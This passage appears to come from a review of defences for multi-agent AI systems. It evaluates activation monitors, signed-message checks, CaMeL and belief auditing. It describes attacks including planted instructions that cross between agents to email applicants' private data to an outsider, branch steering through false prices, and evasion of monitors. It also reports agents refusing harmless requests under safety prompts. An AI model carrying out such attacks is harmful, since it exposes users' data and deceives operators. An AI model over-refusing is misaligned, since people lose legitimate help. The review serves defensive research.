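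Cedar's price would be harder to correct than the falsehoods in MisinfoTask, which all contradict what a well-trained model already knows. If the corrective agent remembered an old laptop price, it could replace a true new price with the old one. Li, Mi and colleagues acknowledge that information from outside sources that changes over time will need other defences. They also say ARGUS requires extra computation, but don't measure how much. Their main comparison includes only runs under attack, so it doesn't show how often ARGUS introduces errors into honest messages.

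### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, the defence is a detector called AcMAS that looks for unusual activations instead of unusual messages. It averages the final layer's activations over a set of honest runs, then measures how far each new response departs from that average:

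δ = 1 − cos(*h*, μ)

Here *h* is the agent's list of activations, μ is the average, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. It then moves the activations partly or fully back to the average and has the model write its response again, so the agent can stay in the group.

In tests with planted prompts, manipulated tool results and poisoned memories, run mainly on GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS detected 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones. Its corrections also restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the attacks.

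| Questions | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 98.6% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 81.3% |
| Multi-step (HotpotQA, exact answers) | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |

If only 1% of agents were compromised, about five in six of AcMAS's alarms would still be false. A false alarm does less harm than with G-Safeguard, though, because AcMAS makes the agent rewrite one response instead of removing the agent. On the researchers' hardware, checking a response took about 3 milliseconds and correcting one took 185.

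These results don't show whether AcMAS would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. It learns what normal activations look like without examples of attacks, but Xu and colleagues set its threshold using labelled attacks of the same kinds that they tested. The best thresholds for the five test sets ranged only from 0.10 to 0.14, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers never tested whether a threshold set without one kind of attack would catch that kind.

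AcMAS failed at first when Xu and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar honest work. With an average built from 100 runs on commonsense questions, it flagged every honest agent that was working on tool-use tasks. It still flagged all of them after the researchers added 100 honest tool-use runs. The false alarm rate fell to 16% after 200 added runs and 7% after 300. Xu and colleagues estimate that discarding the old average and starting again would take only 50 to 100 runs. A company would therefore need new examples whenever its agents took on a different kind of job, and it would have to be sure that no attacker had influenced those examples.

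The tests with false facts also have a flaw. In the paper's example of a poisoned memory, the honest agents are instructed to work out the answer with other agents, while the compromised agents are instructed to answer from the supplied text and convince the others. AcMAS may have detected the different instructions instead of the false fact. A researcher agent that faithfully reports Cedar's false price has the same instructions as usual, so its activations might look normal. Even if AcMAS flagged the agent, moving its activations towards the average couldn't supply the correct price, which the model had never seen.

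A company can use AcMAS only with models whose activations it can read, which excludes models it rents through another company's service. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could evade AcMAS by shifting an agent's activations gradually.

### Four checks at the boundaries between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested defences that check messages passed between agents. The test system analyses financial documents and has six roles: an orchestrator that assigns the work, and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its role. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The paper gives the highest of the three models' success rates for each kind of attack, so a typical rate would be lower.

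They then added four defences:

- Signed messages: each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
- Sanitisers: software at every boundary checks the format and length of each message, and a classifier looks for instructions among the data.
- Limited tools: each agent can call only the tools that its role requires, and software outside the model enforces this.
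- Anomaly detection: a separate agent watches for unexpected recipients, message volumes or sequences of messages.

| Defence | Attacks through user input | Through tool results and descriptions | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
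| With sanitisers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the full set of defences cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the last row of their table averages about 3.2%, whether or not the groups are weighted by number of attacks.

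Two of the results are hard to explain. Signatures stop an outsider from forging a message, but in one of the attacks between agents, a compromised agent writes the harmful message itself, and its software would presumably give it a valid signature. The sanitisers scan every message between agents for instructions, yet they had no effect on attacks through those messages. The paper doesn't explain either result, so it's hard to predict how the defences would perform in another system.

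The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The sanitisers' classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate material. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 29% of legitimate jobs would have at least one message wrongly flagged. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate jobs the system completed with the defences on.

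The researchers revised their attack texts to get past the warnings in the agents' instructions, but not to get past the four new defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to these defences might do better.

Cedar's false price would pass all four checks. The researcher agent would sign its message, the price would be a number in the right format with no instruction attached, the purchasing agent would have permission to place orders, and the messages would follow their usual route.

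### How CaMeL separates decisions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps planted instructions away from the model that decides what to do, rather than trying to recognise them. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and when. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but can't call tools.

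A conventional software interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, explains that the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it can check the labels against a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to strangers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

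Suppose one CaMeL agent handles the whole laptop purchase. Before it contacts the price service, the privileged model writes a program that gets the three offers, finds the lowest price and orders forty laptops from that supplier. Cedar's product notes may contain an instruction to order from Cedar whatever the price, but the privileged model never reads them, so the instruction can't add a step to the program or change its rule for choosing a supplier. At worst, if the program uses the quarantined model to extract the prices, the notes might cause that model to return a wrong number.

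An attacker who supplies a false price doesn't need to change the program. The interpreter compares $745 with $790 and $820, selects Cedar and places the order, as the privileged model planned. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this kind of effect branch steering. Untrusted data can determine which planned branch the program follows, but can't create a new one.

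A stricter policy could forbid any order that depends on untrusted data. But all the prices come from outside the company, so the agent could not then buy anything without a person's approval. That person would also need some way to check the price.

CaMeL may even make a false price harder to notice. An ordinary agent reads the price table and might flag $745 as low. CaMeL's privileged model never sees the table, so any check for odd prices has to be in the program from the start. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar problem with accidental errors. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the program that requested it could continue anyway.

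CaMeL's privileged model also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so CaMeL offers no clear protection against attacks such as ToolHijacker, which put the persuasive text in the description.

### Planted instructions that cross between CaMeL agents

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't make the group safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither of these agents followed it, because their privileged models never read the records.

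The coordinator's program then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can include tool results in the requests they send one another, then in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some user request will let untrusted text affect an agent's plan.

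The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and any data that came from tools. The receiving agent's privileged model can read only the instruction. The program can use the tool data, which is passed separately as labelled variables. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool result.

To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. They set no security policies, so the results reflect only the separation of instructions from data.

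| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Individual CaMeL had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, and every attack that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them on its own, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

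CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer legitimate tasks. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered success by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures occurred because a CaMeL agent has to write its program in advance. An ordinary agent can make an extra call when a result is incomplete, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes a step for that case.

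The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which can miss some indirect ways that untrusted data affects a value. It covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, which excludes debating groups and agents that share a memory.

### A prototype that audits changes of belief

Researchers have tested the proposal for auditable belief updates only as a prototype. In the system that Li, Wang and colleagues propose, a language model turns each incoming message into a proposed change to the agent's beliefs, with its supporting evidence. Before the agent can store the claim and act on it, software checks where the evidence came from, then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it.

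The system gives each belief a strength, and limits how much a single update can change that strength:

*B* = η*Q*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)

*Q* is the quality of the evidence, including whether its sources are independent, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, and *r* measures how much the message relies on pressure such as urgency or appeals to authority. The constant η sets the scale. If η is 1, a well-supported message with *Q* = 0.9, *u* = 0.2 and *r* = 0 could change the belief's strength by up to 0.72, while an urgent message with *Q* = 0.3, *u* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5 could change it by up to 0.12.

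The software traces each piece of evidence back to its origin, so repeated reports from one source count only once. It also adds up successive changes, so an attacker can't avoid the limit by making many small ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues first ran simulations, but these only illustrate the idea because they used invented rules for how agents respond. In a test with 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, GPT-4o mini chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without a defence. The prototype prevented it from ever using that tool, but a plain list of trusted tools did equally well. A third test measured whether the prototype could block deceptive replies to requests that included images. The prototype cut unsafe replies from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of honest ones.

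The most relevant test lasted four rounds and used attacks such as repeating one source's claim or gradually changing what a trusted source said. The agent was again GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Harmful updates accepted, out of 240 | Honest updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source information | 20 | 10 |
| Prototype without the checks for shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |
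| Full prototype | 0 | 0 |

All of the prototype's benefit came from the two checks that the researchers removed in the fourth row. But the attacks were exactly the kinds those checks were designed to detect, and the software had accurate information about where each claim came from. Li, Wang and colleagues haven't tested forged origins, corrupted lists of sources or an attacker who adapts.

The prototype could stop several agents' copies of Cedar's false price from looking like independent confirmation, but it would have much more trouble with the first report of that price. A trusted price service that had made a mistake, or that an attacker had tampered with, would still have a genuine identity and a good record, and its report would contain no pressuring language. The researchers treat the truthfulness of sources as a separate problem.

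### The price of more suspicious agents

Agents can also resist attacks by being more suspicious of one another, but they may then refuse reasonable requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (AAAI, 2025). They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. The message then had to reach another agent that would run the laboratory robot.

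Two of the four defences tested were safety instructions. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to warn the other agents. The remaining two defences, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active version it also remembered warning the other agents.

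In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table averages results for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
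| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented many explosions but made agents much less cooperative. The trade-off was clearest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where the instruction to warn others raised the share of runs without an explosion from 80.6% to 100% but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5, however, both instructions made explosions more common.

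The vaccines had no measurable downside on average, so the trade-off in the paper's title isn't inevitable. One possible reason is that an example shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning makes every odd request seem suspicious. But each model had only 36 runs per defence, and the four defences' average safety scores differ little. The researchers also used only six harmless requests and didn't check whether wary agents did worse at their ordinary work.

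### Which attacks each defence covers

| Defence | Planted instructions | False facts | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | Reduced the effect of an agent instructed to spread a falsehood | Reduced the effect of falsehoods that the model could recognise | None |
| AcMAS | Detected the kinds used to set its threshold | Unclear, because the compromised agents also had different instructions | None |
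| Boundary checks | Reduced | Not tested | None, since the attacks targeted only the earlier warnings |
| CaMeL in each agent | Stopped nearly all | Not designed for them | Failed against an attack that crossed between agents |
| Multi-CaMeL | Stopped all in the test | Not designed for them | None, though its guarantee doesn't depend on the attack's wording |
| Auditable belief updates | Stopped attacks on tool choice | May limit repeated claims, but not a first report from a trusted source | None |
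| Safety instructions and vaccines | Reduced | Not tested separately | None |

The failure of individual CaMeL is a reason to be cautious about the other low attack rates. It stopped all but 0.2% of a standard set of attacks, but researchers who understood its design found a way around it. Nobody has looked for weak points in ARGUS, AcMAS or the boundary checks in the same way. The evidence for the warning against self-copying messages is stronger, because Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for messages that could get past it.

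None of these defences replaces a second source for catching a false price that the model can't check from memory, but they could make a second source more useful. A CaMeL program could query two price services and stop if they disagreed, and an audit of where each price came from could show whether the services were independent.
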